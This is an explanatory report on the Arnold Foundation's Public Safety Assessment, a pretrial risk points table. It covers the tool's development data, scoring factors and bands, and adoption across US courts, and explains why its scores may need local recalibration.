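# The Arnold Public Safety Assessment: adoption across US jurisdictions without local recalibration

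## What the Public Safety Assessment is and how it was built

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table that US courts use when deciding whether an arrested person can go home to await trial. A court officer adds up points for nine facts about the person's age, record and current charge. The sums give estimates of how likely the person is to miss a hearing, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for violence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, released the table in 2013 and lets courts use it for free. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, as do many individual counties and cities, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organization that publishes the official guides to the PSA and trains courts in its use.

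The official rules require all of these courts to use the same point values. The developers derived those values from records that end in 2011, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2013) called the tool a "universal" risk assessment at its launch. Of the four statewide users, only Kentucky had supplied state-court records, so a judge in Phoenix or Newark sees a score based on data from other courts. How much that matters depends on how the tool works and what data it was built from.

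### The decision at the first hearing

*Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that more than ten million people a year are booked into jail in the United States, and that they usually come before a judge within 24 to 36 hours. The judge tells the defendant the charges and may take a plea. Some courts decide on release at the same hearing, while others decide later. The National Center for State Courts, following the American Bar Association, lists four options: release on only a promise to return ("own recognizance"), release with monitoring but no payment, money bail, and detention without bail. PolitiFact defines cash bail as money that a defendant pays to get out of jail and gets back by appearing in court.

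For most of American history, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial could consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. *Pretrial Risk Assessment in the Federal Court* (VanNostrand and Keebler, 2009) traces the change in the federal courts to the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which let judges also detain people to protect the community. Most states now recognize both aims. The law still presumes the defendant innocent, and the Supreme Court has held that liberty before trial is "the norm" and detention the "carefully limited exception". Yet the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 68% of people in local jails at midyear 2024, some 450,700 of them, had not been convicted of the charge they were held on.

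DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Public Safety Assessment* that judges often make the release decision quickly and with incomplete information. Two judges can also weigh the same record quite differently. The PSA gives judges additional information but does not itself recommend a decision. Each court system writes a grid, called the release matrix, that converts the scores into a suggested release condition, and the judge remains free to decide otherwise.

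### Nine factors, three sums

Several earlier pretrial tools required an interview with the defendant and gave points for unemployment, unstable housing or drug use. A court officer can score the PSA from criminal-history and court records alone, and age is the only factor unrelated to the current charge or the person's past dealings with the courts. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation at first kept the points confidential, and pilot courts signed nondisclosure forms. It later published them in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's official scoring sheet, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), uses the same values.

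The assessment calculates three separate sums. FTA stands for failure to appear, meaning a missed hearing. NCA stands for new criminal activity, meaning a new arrest during release (the official guides now use "new criminal arrest"). NVCA stands for new violent criminal activity, meaning a new arrest for a violent offense during release.

| Factor | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|
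| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
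| Missed hearings in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The table has eleven rows for nine factors because the violent charge and the prior convictions each appear in more than one form.

*Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) defines what counts toward a defendant's score. Juvenile records do not count, and neither do charges for which the law allows no jail time. A missed hearing counts only if the court issued a warrant for it, not if the judge merely set a new date. A sentence to incarceration counts only if it is a single sentence of 14 days or more. A charge on which the court has deferred the outcome, for example during a diversion program, counts as pending but not as a conviction. This has the odd result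 that a person midway through diversion gets three points on the NCA sum for a charge that would have added one point as an old misdemeanor conviction.

The tool then groups the FTA and NCA sums into bands from 1 to 6. Lovins and Magnuson explain that the developers merged neighboring sums where they found no discernible difference in outcomes, so 3 and 4 FTA points both give band 4. The table below also shows the share of people in each band in the developers' data who went on to fail, according to a Stanford Law School (2019) factsheet that an Arnold Ventures researcher reviewed.

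| Band | FTA points | Missed a hearing (development data) | NCA points | New arrest (development data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1–2 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 3–4 | 23% |
| 4 | 3–4 | 31% | 5–6 | 30% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 35% | 7–8 | 48% |
| 6 | 7 | 40% | 9–13 | 55% |

The percentages apply to the scales as the developers first built them. The tool changed slightly afterwards (DeMichele and colleagues mention modifications that Kentucky adopted in mid-2014), so the percentages may not exactly match today's bands.

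The judge sees the NVCA sum only as a violence flag, which is "yes" if the sum is 4 or more and "no" otherwise. In the development data, the rate of new violent arrests rose from 1.3% on the lowest step of the NVCA scale to 11.1% on the highest. It was 3.9% on the step just below the flag's cutoff and 4.3% on the step just above it.

### One person, scored

A hypothetical defendant is 22 years old. He has another charge pending, one prior conviction for a nonviolent misdemeanor, and one missed hearing in the past two years. He has never served a sentence.

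On the NCA sum he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing, for a total of 7, which is band 5. On the FTA sum he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the recent missed hearing, for a total of 4, which is band 4. His NVCA sum is 2, from the pending charge and the conviction, if the new charge is not violent. If the police arrested him for a bar fight, the violent charge adds 2 points, and the total of 4 triggers the flag even though he has no violent convictions.

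Small changes in the facts would make a large difference to his NCA score. If the arrest had come after his twenty-third birthday, his NCA sum would be 5 and his band 4, and the corresponding rate in the development data would drop from 48% to 30%. If a court had instead dismissed the pending charge before the new offense, the sum would be 4 and the band 3. His FTA band would stay at 4 in both cases. Any tool with six bands and whole-number points will have steps like these, wherever its developers set the cutoffs, and each step needs to be supported by data.

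### Where the records came from

The foundation described its sources in *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The developers, Marie VanNostrand of the consulting firm Luminosity and the criminologist Christopher Lowenkamp, looked for datasets that covered more than one jurisdiction and had already been used to build or test a pretrial tool then in service. Most earlier tools had come from a single county. The few that drew on several counties combined missed hearings and new arrests into one score. The developers wanted to keep that breadth but score the two outcomes separately.

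Nine datasets qualified. Seven came from states:

- Colorado: ten counties, Denver among them
- Connecticut: all eight counties
- Florida: six counties
- Kentucky: all 120 counties
- Maine: three counties
- Ohio: seven counties
- Virginia: 35 cities and counties, under ten pretrial agencies

The eighth dataset covered the federal courts outside the District of Columbia and had been used to build the federal system's own risk tool. The ninth came from the District, whose pretrial agency also had a risk tool.

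The state lists add up to 189 cities and counties. Adding the 94 federal judicial districts (93 plus the District of Columbia) brings the total to 283, which official descriptions round to "roughly 300 jurisdictions". The launch statement said "more than 300". Local adoption is less widespread than the total suggests, because 120 of the 189 local jurisdictions are counties in Kentucky. The list includes no local courts in California, Texas, New York or Illinois.

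Reusing data from another tool was practical, since somebody had presumably already linked each defendant's record to what happened after release. But it meant the records were not a random sample from American courts. The foundation estimated in 2013 that fewer than 10% of courts used data-driven risk assessments, so the records came largely from that minority, places that had an agency to collect such information and a habit of using it.

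The nine datasets held 1,515,051 cases, dated from October 2001 to December 2011. The developers used 746,525 of them, a little under half. They kept cases in which the defendant was released before the case ended, because a person jailed until the verdict cannot skip a hearing or commit a crime outside. The points therefore reflect the behavior of people whom judges chose to release or who could pay their bail. Stanford Law School also attributes some of the exclusions to incomplete records.

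How much each source contributed is harder to establish because the foundation's document gives no breakdown. DeMichele and colleagues put the number of federal cases in the original 1.5 million at about 900,000. In VanNostrand and Keebler's study of 565,178 federal defendants from 2001 to 2007, judges ordered detention for about 60%. If the same proportion held in the PSA's data, removing detained defendants would have left about 360,000 federal cases, close to half of the 746,525 that remained.

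The federal share matters because federal defendants on release rarely fail. VanNostrand and Keebler sorted them into five risk levels, and the share who posed a danger by committing new crimes ran from 0.9% at the lowest level to 9.8% at the highest. In the PSA's development data, the rate in the lowest NCA band is 10%. The two studies may not count new crimes in the same way, but a simple pool with that many federal cases would probably not produce bands that run from 10% to 55%. Perhaps the developers averaged across datasets instead of pooling the cases, or took the published rates from only part of the data. Either way, it is not clear which population a rate such as "48% in band 5" describes.

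### From 960 candidates to nine factors

The datasets contained 960 possible risk factors, covering past arrests, convictions and missed hearings, as well as drug and alcohol use, mental health, family, work and housing. DeMichele and colleagues outline the selection process, drawing on unpublished material by Luminosity. The developers first measured how strongly each variable was associated with each outcome, which gave them hundreds of effect sizes (standard measures of the strength of a relationship). They averaged these and kept only variables whose effect sizes were at least one standard deviation above the mean.

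To pass a second test, a factor had to be associated with a rise of at least 5 percent in missed hearings or new arrests or, for the violence scale, with a near doubling of the rate. The developers also preferred factors that an officer could find in records. Stanford Law School quotes their finding that, for all three outcomes, interview answers "did not improve the risk assessment's predictive performance". This is the main empirical argument for a tool without an interview, and it comes from the developers' own summary of their results.

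The procedure aimed to find what the foundation called "the strongest predictors—across jurisdictions", rather than factors that work especially well in one place. A factor with a strong effect in Denver and none in Cincinnati would tend to lose out to one with a moderate effect in both. This is a sensible way to build a tool for general use, and a reason to think that its ranking of people might hold in other places. It does not make the failure rate in each band hold there too, since the same factors can identify the riskier people in two places where the share of people who fail differs widely.

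The points come from a logistic regression, the usual method for estimating how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. It expresses each factor's effect as an odds ratio. If the odds of missing court are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and a pending charge has an odds ratio of 2, a pending charge raises the odds to 2 to 4 (about a 33% chance). Lowenkamp told the Stanford group that the developers set the weights from these ratios and rounded them to make scoring easier and help the tool generalize better.

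Besides rounding, the PSA simplifies the regression by adding points instead of multiplying odds ratios. In the regression, two factors that each have an odds ratio of 2 together raise the odds fourfold, for example from 1:4 to 1:1. The PSA's sum is therefore an approximation that puts people in roughly the right order, and no formula converts 7 points into a probability. To estimate the probability of arrest at 7 points, someone has to count arrests among released people with that sum, and the result will depend on whose records they use.

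After fitting the tool, the developers tested it on other cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Summary* (2021) gives the number of cases as 500,000, from a different mix of jurisdictions. Few details about these cases are available. DeMichele and colleagues, citing unpublished training materials, report that they came from the Northeast, the Southwest, the Midwest and two states. The foundation's 2013 summary, as quoted in the Stanford factsheet, mentions one state and one major city. When DeMichele's group wrote, more than 38 jurisdictions were using the PSA, and the group knew of no earlier outside study of its accuracy.

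### The measures

Kentucky's data can illustrate the few terms that are central to arguments about moving a score from one jurisdiction to another. DeMichele and colleagues had records of 164,597 cases there, booked between July 2013 and December 2014, in which the defendant was released before trial.

The base rate is the share of released people in a place who have the outcome. In Kentucky, 14.8% of the released cases involved a missed hearing, 10.6% a new arrest and 1.1% a new violent arrest.

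Validation means testing the unchanged tool on local data. To do this, the group scored each Kentucky case with the official points and compared the scores with the actual outcomes.

Validation studies usually measure how well a tool ranks cases by using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kentucky's AUC for NCA was 0.650. Criminal justice researchers conventionally call anything from 0.64 to 0.70 good, which is a lenient standard.

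Calibration is whether a given score matches the failure rate that people take it to stand for. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that advises on such tools, explains that a risk estimate of 60% means that 60% of the people with that score reoffended in the study behind the tool. For the PSA's NCA band 5, the rate was 48% in the development data but 19.7% in Kentucky. A Kentucky judge who took band 5 to mean roughly even odds of a new arrest would have overstated the risk more than twofold. The AUC of 0.650 would not have revealed the error, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

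Recalibration corrects that kind of error without changing the points. Kentucky could tell its judges that band 5 means a rate of about one in five, or redraw the bands so that each band's actual rate is closer to its intended rate.

Re-weighting goes further by re-estimating the points themselves from local records. Age is a natural candidate for this in Kentucky. Being under 23 adds 2 of the 13 possible NCA points, yet its correlation with new arrests in the Kentucky data was 0.000. Young defendants have had less time to build up a record, so youth could still add risk among people with similar records. Only a new regression could show whether it does. Localization is the general term for recalibrating, re-weighting or changing the factors to suit a place.

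The official rules allow only some of these options. In its 2021 summary, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises courts to validate the PSA before using it or after the first year, and to validate it again every few years. It forbids them to change the nine factors, the point values or the conversion into bands. A county may therefore work out what band 5 means among its own defendants and print that figure on the judge's report, but it may not move the boundary between bands 4 and 5 or remove the two points the 22-year-old gets for his age.

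## Where the tool was adopted and what each place changed

Kentucky's courts were the first to use the PSA statewide. In 2013 it replaced their own tool, which they had used to score defendants since 2006. Jurisdictions have also borrowed tools other than the PSA. Kershaw County, South Carolina, and Lafayette Parish, Louisiana, were still using Kentucky's old tool in 2019, according to *National Tools*, an inventory of pretrial tools by the Media Mobilizing Project, an advocacy group.

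### How the tool spread

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation next announced pilots in four Arizona counties; Mesa, Arizona; Santa Cruz County, California; and Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Several Colorado judges were also to try the tool. In a second announcement, the foundation added 21 jurisdictions, for a total of 29. These were the other 11 Arizona counties, all of New Jersey, Cook County (Chicago) and two other Illinois counties, one county each in Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Washington and Wisconsin, and one jurisdiction that the foundation had not yet named.

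Such totals are a poor measure of reach, since the 29 include Kentucky, with its 120 counties, once and Arizona 16 times. An announcement also does not prove that a jurisdiction used the tool. The Pennsylvania county on the list was Allegheny (Pittsburgh), which the Media Mobilizing Project later described as the home of a separate tool that two neighboring counties had borrowed. Arizona's commitment is easier to document, because the state's chief justice signed an order on May 7, 2015, approving the PSA for statewide use, according to Arizona Courts' *Pretrial Initiatives and Taskforces*.

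Several large court systems began using the tool in 2016 and 2017. San Francisco started in May 2016 and New Jersey on January 1, 2017, the day a constitutional amendment first let the state's judges detain defendants without bail. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, followed in June 2017, as Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg report in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025). The foundation announced the Houston courts' adoption in *Data-Driven Tool Gives Harris County Judges New Way to Assess Defendants*, and a later study of the tool there covers cases from July 2017 on. The Cleveland Municipal Court started in October 2017 (Cleveland Municipal Court, 2017).

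The foundation worked with a limited number of sites until July 2018, when it opened the tool to everyone, with a website of guides and a help desk (*Pretrial Risk Assessment Now Available to All Interested Jurisdictions*, 2018). About 40 jurisdictions were using the PSA by then, and more than 600 had expressed interest. Two years earlier, a foundation official told Route Fifty that 30 jurisdictions were using or preparing to use it and that there had been more than 200 serious inquiries (*New Jersey Courts IT Team Preps for the State's Landmark Bail Reforms*).

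The official, Matt Alsdorf, blamed the slow pace partly on record-keeping: "By and large, criminal justice data across the country is dismal." Many courts could not reliably retrieve the nine facts used to calculate the score. Those courts would also struggle to collect the outcome data needed to recalibrate it.

Spokane County, Washington, first tried to build its own tool. It had written the software, but for a long time could not get the data transfers it needed from the state courts' office. When approval came, months of programming remained, and officials abandoned the project. The Spokesman-Review reported that the county planned to switch to the PSA, which was free, in the second half of 2019.

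New Mexico began extending the tool beyond Bernalillo County in about February 2020. Six more judicial districts had it by June 2023, and 12 of the state's 13 had it by December 2025. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, started using it on June 1, 2023, and Thurston County, Washington, that October, according to The Chronicle's *Thurston County judges using new risk tool to inform bail decisions*.

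Multnomah County had been using a modified version of a tool from Virginia. Lovins and Magnuson explain that the old tool required staff to ask each defendant three questions, which limited how many people they could score before the first hearing. The county wanted scores for everyone and got them by switching to the Public Safety Assessment, which needs only records. The switch meant giving up a tool that local officials could alter. The Media Mobilizing Project found that many counties, including Riverside County in California, had adjusted the Virginia tool, though some may never have tested their versions.

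### How many courts use it, and who stopped

The latest full count is from about 2020, when the Media Mobilizing Project found the PSA in at least five entire states and 59 counties elsewhere. About 56.3 million people lived in those places, compared with 31.4 million for the next most widespread tool, from Ohio. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) currently gives no total number of places, but it says the PSA is used for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

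The current number of users could be higher or lower than the old count. New Mexico's expansion has added users since 2020, but a court that stops using the tool has little reason to announce it. Lists of studies don't establish the number either, because they can include places that weren't using the tool. For example, APPR's *PSA Research* includes a validation in Pierce County, Washington, where researchers scored old bookings to see how the tool would have performed if the county had been using it.

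Iowa publicly stopped using the PSA after a pilot in four counties. Polk County (Des Moines) began the pilot in January 2018, and three more counties joined by July, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*. Researchers at Harvard Law School had started a randomized trial in two of the four. In spring 2018, Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed a ban on the tool but ordered state agencies to end their part in the pilot on December 31. The trial needed four years of data (Iowa Public Radio, 2018), so its early results could not show whether the tool had any effect. A 2019 law barred courts from using the PSA in release decisions until the legislature authorizes it.

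Legislators said they worried about transparency, and Reynolds mentioned doubts about whether the tool considered all the appropriate factors. Bleeding Heartland, a political site that favored the pilot, pointed instead to campaign donations from the owner of Iowa's largest bail bonding company. Neither side said much about whether the tool's points, which were fitted to other states' records, suited Iowa.

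### Whose records were in the data

Twenty-five of the 29 jurisdictions in the foundation's second announcement were in states whose own courts had supplied no records for the tool's development. A comparison of the announcement with *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* shows that only two places, Kentucky and Volusia County in Florida, certainly had local cases in the development data. Lucas County (Toledo) was a partial match, since seven other Ohio counties had supplied data. The remaining jurisdiction was unnamed.

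The pattern seems similar among later adopters. The data used to develop the tool included Cuyahoga County, where Cleveland is, but not San Francisco, Houston, Albuquerque, Portland, the Iowa pilot counties or any Utah state court. From those places' states, it included only federal court cases.

The pattern arose partly because the developers relied on data from existing tools, and the states that supplied the data tended to have less need for a new tool. Around 2020 the Media Mobilizing Project found Connecticut using its own tool statewide, 22 Colorado counties using Colorado's, and nine Florida counties using Florida's. Virginia and Ohio had also kept tools developed in their states. The PSA appealed most to courts that had no tool or were dissatisfied with the one they had, and most of those courts had contributed no data to its development.

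A jurisdiction's inclusion in the data did not guarantee a close fit, though, as the low arrest rate in Kentucky's band 5 showed. Kentucky was one of nine sources, so its courts could differ from the average almost as much as courts outside the data.

### What every court must keep the same

APPR's core requirements, in *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), include not altering the scoring and reporting the three scores separately. APPR prohibits scoring by hand, so staff must use software. Arizona's copy of APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) also requires courts to define the factors and outcomes as the original researchers did.

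APPR lists local validation as a best practice, so a court can meet every core requirement without testing the tool on its own cases.

Even the fixed part of the tool depends on records that vary from place to place. New Jersey's software searches roughly 40 million records in about a dozen state systems, as well as federal databases, and the state's courts expected it to produce an assessment in about five minutes. When Multnomah County launched its system, the software filled in local charges, convictions and missed hearings, but staff had to type in convictions from the rest of Oregon and other states, according to Multnomah County's *Pretrial Reform Briefing* (2023). If a clerk overlooks an old felony from another state, the defendant's score comes out lower even though the point values are the same.

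New Jersey's head of information technology told Route Fifty that the state's program could easily accommodate a revised model, so the obstacles to changing the points were not in the software.

### What each court decides for itself

Local officials choose which cases to score. Bernalillo County used the tool only for felonies. Severson and colleagues call this unique, since other courts typically score misdemeanors too. Multnomah County scores every adult booked into jail on a new charge.

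Jurisdictions also decide how judges see the result, sometimes departing from APPR's core requirements, under which courts must report both the six bands and the violence flag. Kentucky showed its judges raw scores with low, medium and high labels instead of the bands. Multnomah County calculates the flag but leaves it off the judge's report because officials there thought it could mislead.

Each jurisdiction decides how the scores affect release. In Kentucky, defendants with low or moderate scores can go home without seeing a judge unless their charge or history excludes them. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes* lists the exclusions, which include contempt, bail jumping and violating a protection order. Everyone else goes before a judge, who receives the specialist's findings. A defendant rated "high" instead of "moderate" may therefore have to wait for a judge's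 decision instead of leaving jail at once, so it is important that the labels match Kentucky's actual failure rates.

According to KOB 4's *Court 'clarifies' how judges use tool in pretrial detention hearings*, the court in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, announced that judges may consult the tool when setting release conditions, such as an ankle monitor, but not when deciding whether to detain someone. The district attorney welcomed the announcement and said the tool had been improperly influencing detention decisions. The local head of the public defenders called the announcement a clarification of the existing process. New Mexico's other districts have their own release matrices, so two people with identical scores can receive different recommendations depending on the district.

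### Multnomah County's matrix, cell by cell

In Multnomah County, staff use a matrix to set how closely officials monitor a person after release. The person's FTA band determines the row, and the NCA band determines the column.

| | NCA 1 | NCA 2 | NCA 3 | NCA 4 | NCA 5 | NCA 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTA 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| FTA 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| FTA 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
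| FTA 4 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| FTA 5 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FTA 6 | – | – | – | 3 | 3 | 3+ |

Level 0 is release on a promise to return, with no monitoring. People at Level 1 phone the county's pretrial office once a month. At Level 2 they phone the sheriff's monitoring program every other week, and at Level 3 every week. Level 3+ adds a monthly in-person visit and possibly electronic monitoring. Someone who complies for six weeks in a row moves down a level.

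The 11 blank cells are combinations that the points cannot produce. A person with no FTA points has no pending charge, no conviction and no missed hearings. They can get NCA points only for being under 23, which adds 2 points and puts them in band 2 at most. A person with all 7 FTA points has a pending charge, a conviction and repeated missed hearings, which together add at least 6 NCA points and put them in band 4 or higher. That leaves 25 usable cells, seven of them at Level 0.

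The hypothetical 22-year-old from the previous section, with FTA band 4 and NCA band 5, is placed at Level 2 and checks in by phone every other week. If he had been arrested after his twenty-third birthday, his NCA band would be 4 and he would check in once a month. If he had been in a bar fight, the judge's report would not show the violence flag. A wrong estimate for band 5 would harm him less here than in a place where that band leads to a recommendation of detention.

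The grid also reflects judgments that don't follow from the points. A person in FTA band 2 and NCA band 5 gets Level 2, but one in FTA band 5 and NCA band 2 gets Level 1. Bands 3 and 5 show the same asymmetry. The people who drew the grid evidently worried more about new arrests than about missed hearings, and another county could reasonably have done the opposite. They also seem to have drawn it without local failure rates for each band, because the county scheduled its validation study for after the launch.

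A county could informally recalibrate the tool through its matrix, but it would first need to know its local failure rates. If its band 5 defendants failed no more often than band 4 defendants elsewhere, it could give them lighter monitoring without changing the points.

The 2024 order extended the matrix to decisions about release before the first hearing. According to the county's 2023 briefing, a standing order from the presiding judge had governed those decisions, and the PSA had governed monitoring afterwards. Under Multnomah County's *Criteria for Overriding Circumstances*, an exhibit to the 2024 order, staff sort charges into three categories, the third of which means holding the person for a hearing. Anyone whose scores fall at Level 1 or above moves from the first category to the second. Officials had drawn the line between Levels 0 and 1 to decide who must phone in, but it now also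 affects how staff treat people who have not yet seen a judge.

### New Jersey's change of May 2017

New Jersey's matrix, which the state calls a decision-making framework, can recommend detention. From the start, it did so for some charges, including murder, sexual assault, carjacking and escape. Under APPR's 2022 guidance, a matrix should never include detention or financial conditions.

In May 2017, about four months after the launch, the state's Supreme Court approved a longer list. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* sets out the new rules:

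- Anyone facing one of 13 weapons charges would get a "no release" recommendation. Eight of the charges came under the Graves Act, the state's gun-crime law, and five involved other weapons, such as explosives.
- Eight further weapons charges would bring a recommendation for stricter monitoring.
- Anyone with pending charges from two earlier releases would automatically get a "no release" recommendation.

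The new rules did not change the nine factors, the points or the bands. For example, a 30-year-old with no record and no pending charges who is arrested for possessing an assault firearm has 0 points on both main scales. The judge's report would put this person in band 1 for both missed hearings and new arrests before and after the change, but after it the report would also recommend against release. Prosecutors can ask for detention whatever the recommendation.

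Under its rule on repeat arrests, New Jersey's framework now separates a person whom courts have already released twice from someone with a single open case. The NCA sum doesn't reflect this difference, because a pending charge adds 3 points whether the person has one open case or five.

Judge Glenn Grant, who ran New Jersey's court administration, introduced the changes by saying that the PSA was "not a static instrument" and that the state had always planned to refine it with experience. He said the courts had reviewed data and listened to concerns from the criminal justice community, and the Arnold Foundation supplied an analysis. But the courts refined only the recommendation. To include the same concern about repeat arrests in the points, the state would have had to estimate how much a second open case raises the risk of another arrest in New Jersey, which it did not need to do to add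 a line to the framework.

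## What theory says can go wrong when a score moves to a new place

New Jersey changed its recommendations because officials had local experience that the points did not reflect. Statisticians who study prediction tools sort such mismatches by type, because the type determines the remedy. Much of their advice comes from medicine, where researchers often test a risk score from one hospital on patients in another. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 papers of this advice, and most of it also applies to the PSA.

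A new place can differ in which people its courts score, how often released people fail, how strongly each factor predicts failure, and what counts as a failure. Counties probably differ in several of these ways at once.

### A different mix of people

Suppose police in one county book nearly everyone they arrest into jail, while police in the next county write citations for minor offenses and book mainly people with long records. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the score has only two levels. In both counties, 10% of released people at the low level miss court, and 40% at the high level do. People at the high level make up 50% of those released in the first county and 90% in the second.

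A given score corresponds to the same risk of missing court in both counties, so the score needs no correction. Yet its AUC is 0.70 in the first county and 0.56 in the second, where a person who missed court and a person who did not usually have the same score. Binuya and colleagues therefore advise researchers to compare the people in the two places before interpreting a difference in AUC.

The mix of defendants can also differ in ways that the score does not record, which changes the failure rate within a score band. Ferguson, De La Cerda and Guerin (2020), in *Failure to Appear and New Criminal Activity*, measured outcomes in 6,194 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. People missed hearings in 23.0% of property cases and 22.4% of drug cases, but in only 11.4% of violent cases. Charge type adds no points to the failure-to-appear score, but people with violent charges tended to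 have lower scores, which explains part of the gap. If a gap remains among people with equal scores, a county that books more drug cases will see a higher rate of missed hearings in every band.

### A different base rate

Suppose 20% of defendants with a certain score missed a hearing in the original data, which is odds of 1 to 4. In the new place, most defendants live far from the courthouse and have no bus, so everyone's odds of missing a hearing are twice as high, at 2 to 4. The same score now means a 33% chance of missing a hearing, but the ranking of defendants by risk stays the same.

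The table below applies this arithmetic to the NCA bands, starting from the rates in the development data.

| NCA band | Development data | Odds doubled | Odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 26% | 8% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| 5 | 48% | 65% | 32% |
| 6 | 55% | 71% | 38% |

A judge who takes band 3 to mean a risk of about one in four would be roughly right in the original data, but would underestimate the risk where the odds are doubled and overestimate it where they are halved. Differences of this size are realistic, since Kentucky's rate of 19.7% in band 5 corresponds to about a quarter of the original odds.

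### A different link between a factor and the outcome

A pending charge adds 3 points to the NCA sum no matter how quickly a county closes its cases. In a county that closes most cases within two months, a pending charge means police arrested the person recently. In a county with a two-year backlog, it may date from a single arrest long ago, and it is probably a weaker predictor of what the person will do next month.

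This problem is harder to fix than a different base rate because it puts people in the wrong order. Someone whose only risk factor is an old open case gets 3 points, while someone with a prior misdemeanor and a prior felony conviction gets 2. In the slow county that order may be backwards, and raising or lowering everyone's estimate would not change it.

### A different definition or record of the outcome

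Ferguson's team counted a missed hearing when the court issued a warrant for it. One judge may issue a warrant the same morning, while another gives the defendant a week to call, so defendants who behave identically can have different failure rates.

Failure rates also depend on how long cases last. If 3% of the people not yet rearrested are arrested each month, 11% will have a new arrest after four months and 31% after a year. In Bernalillo County, defendants whose felony cases moved to the district court after an indictment had more time to fail than those whose cases ended in the lower court. The two groups had very different failure rates, but Ferguson's team reported them together. The team also left out cases that were still open, which probably removed many of the longest ones.

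Police and prosecutors affect the count of new arrests. Of the 1,042 Bernalillo cases with new charges, 350 involved nothing worse than a misdemeanor. The rate is 16.8% when every new charge counts, but it would be about 11% for the same people and conduct if only felonies counted.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, avoided the problem of case length by using fixed periods of six months and two years. They counted only new charges that led to a conviction, so their rates depend on how often local prosecutors win convictions.

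### The ladder of updates

Updates to a score range from changing one number to replacing the questions. The formulas use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logistic regression estimates the logit of the failure probability *p* as a sum, which the formulas below call *L*:

*L* = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a factor, each β is its weight, and the intercept α sets the overall level of risk.

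| Update | Formula or example | Can the AUC change? | Do the PSA's rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | logit *p* = *a* + *L* | No | Yes, by reporting local failure rates |
| Refit intercept and slope | logit *p* = *a* + *b* × *L* | No, if *b* is positive | Yes, by reporting local failure rates |
| Re-cut the bands | 6–8 points become band 5 | Usually a little | No |
| Re-weight the items | new values for α and every β | Yes | No |
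| Change the items | add or drop an *x* | Yes | No |

Shifting the intercept corrects for a different base rate. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* does this by running a regression on the new cases that keeps *L* as it is and estimates only *a*. In the example of the distant courthouse, the logit of 20% is −1.39. Doubling the odds adds 0.69, the logarithm of 2, which gives −0.69, or 33%.

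Refitting the slope as well as the intercept corrects predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains how to read the intercept, *a*, and the slope, *b*. If the old predictions already fit, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A negative *a* means the old predictions were too high overall, and a *b* below 1 means the old weights were larger than the new data support.

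The PSA has no published equation for *L*, so a county would use the sum of the points instead and estimate *a* and *b* from its own cases. If the result for new arrests were logit *p* = −2.5 + 0.15 × points, each point would multiply the odds by 1.16. The 22-year-old with 7 points would have a 19% chance of a new arrest, which would fall to 15% when he turned 23 and had 5 points. Each sum has its own estimate, so he would no longer cross a sharp line between two bands.

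Neither update helps much when the factors relate differently to outcomes in the new place. According to the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, researchers may then have to re-estimate the individual weights.

### What the AUC cannot detect

The AUC compares people in pairs, one who failed and one who did not. If their scores are 7 and 4 points, the update changes these to *a* + 7*b* and *a* + 4*b*, and the first is still larger as long as *b* is positive. Converting the logits into probabilities also keeps the order. Every pair, including ties, is therefore ordered as before, and the AUC stays the same. A negative *b* would change the AUC by reversing the whole ranking.

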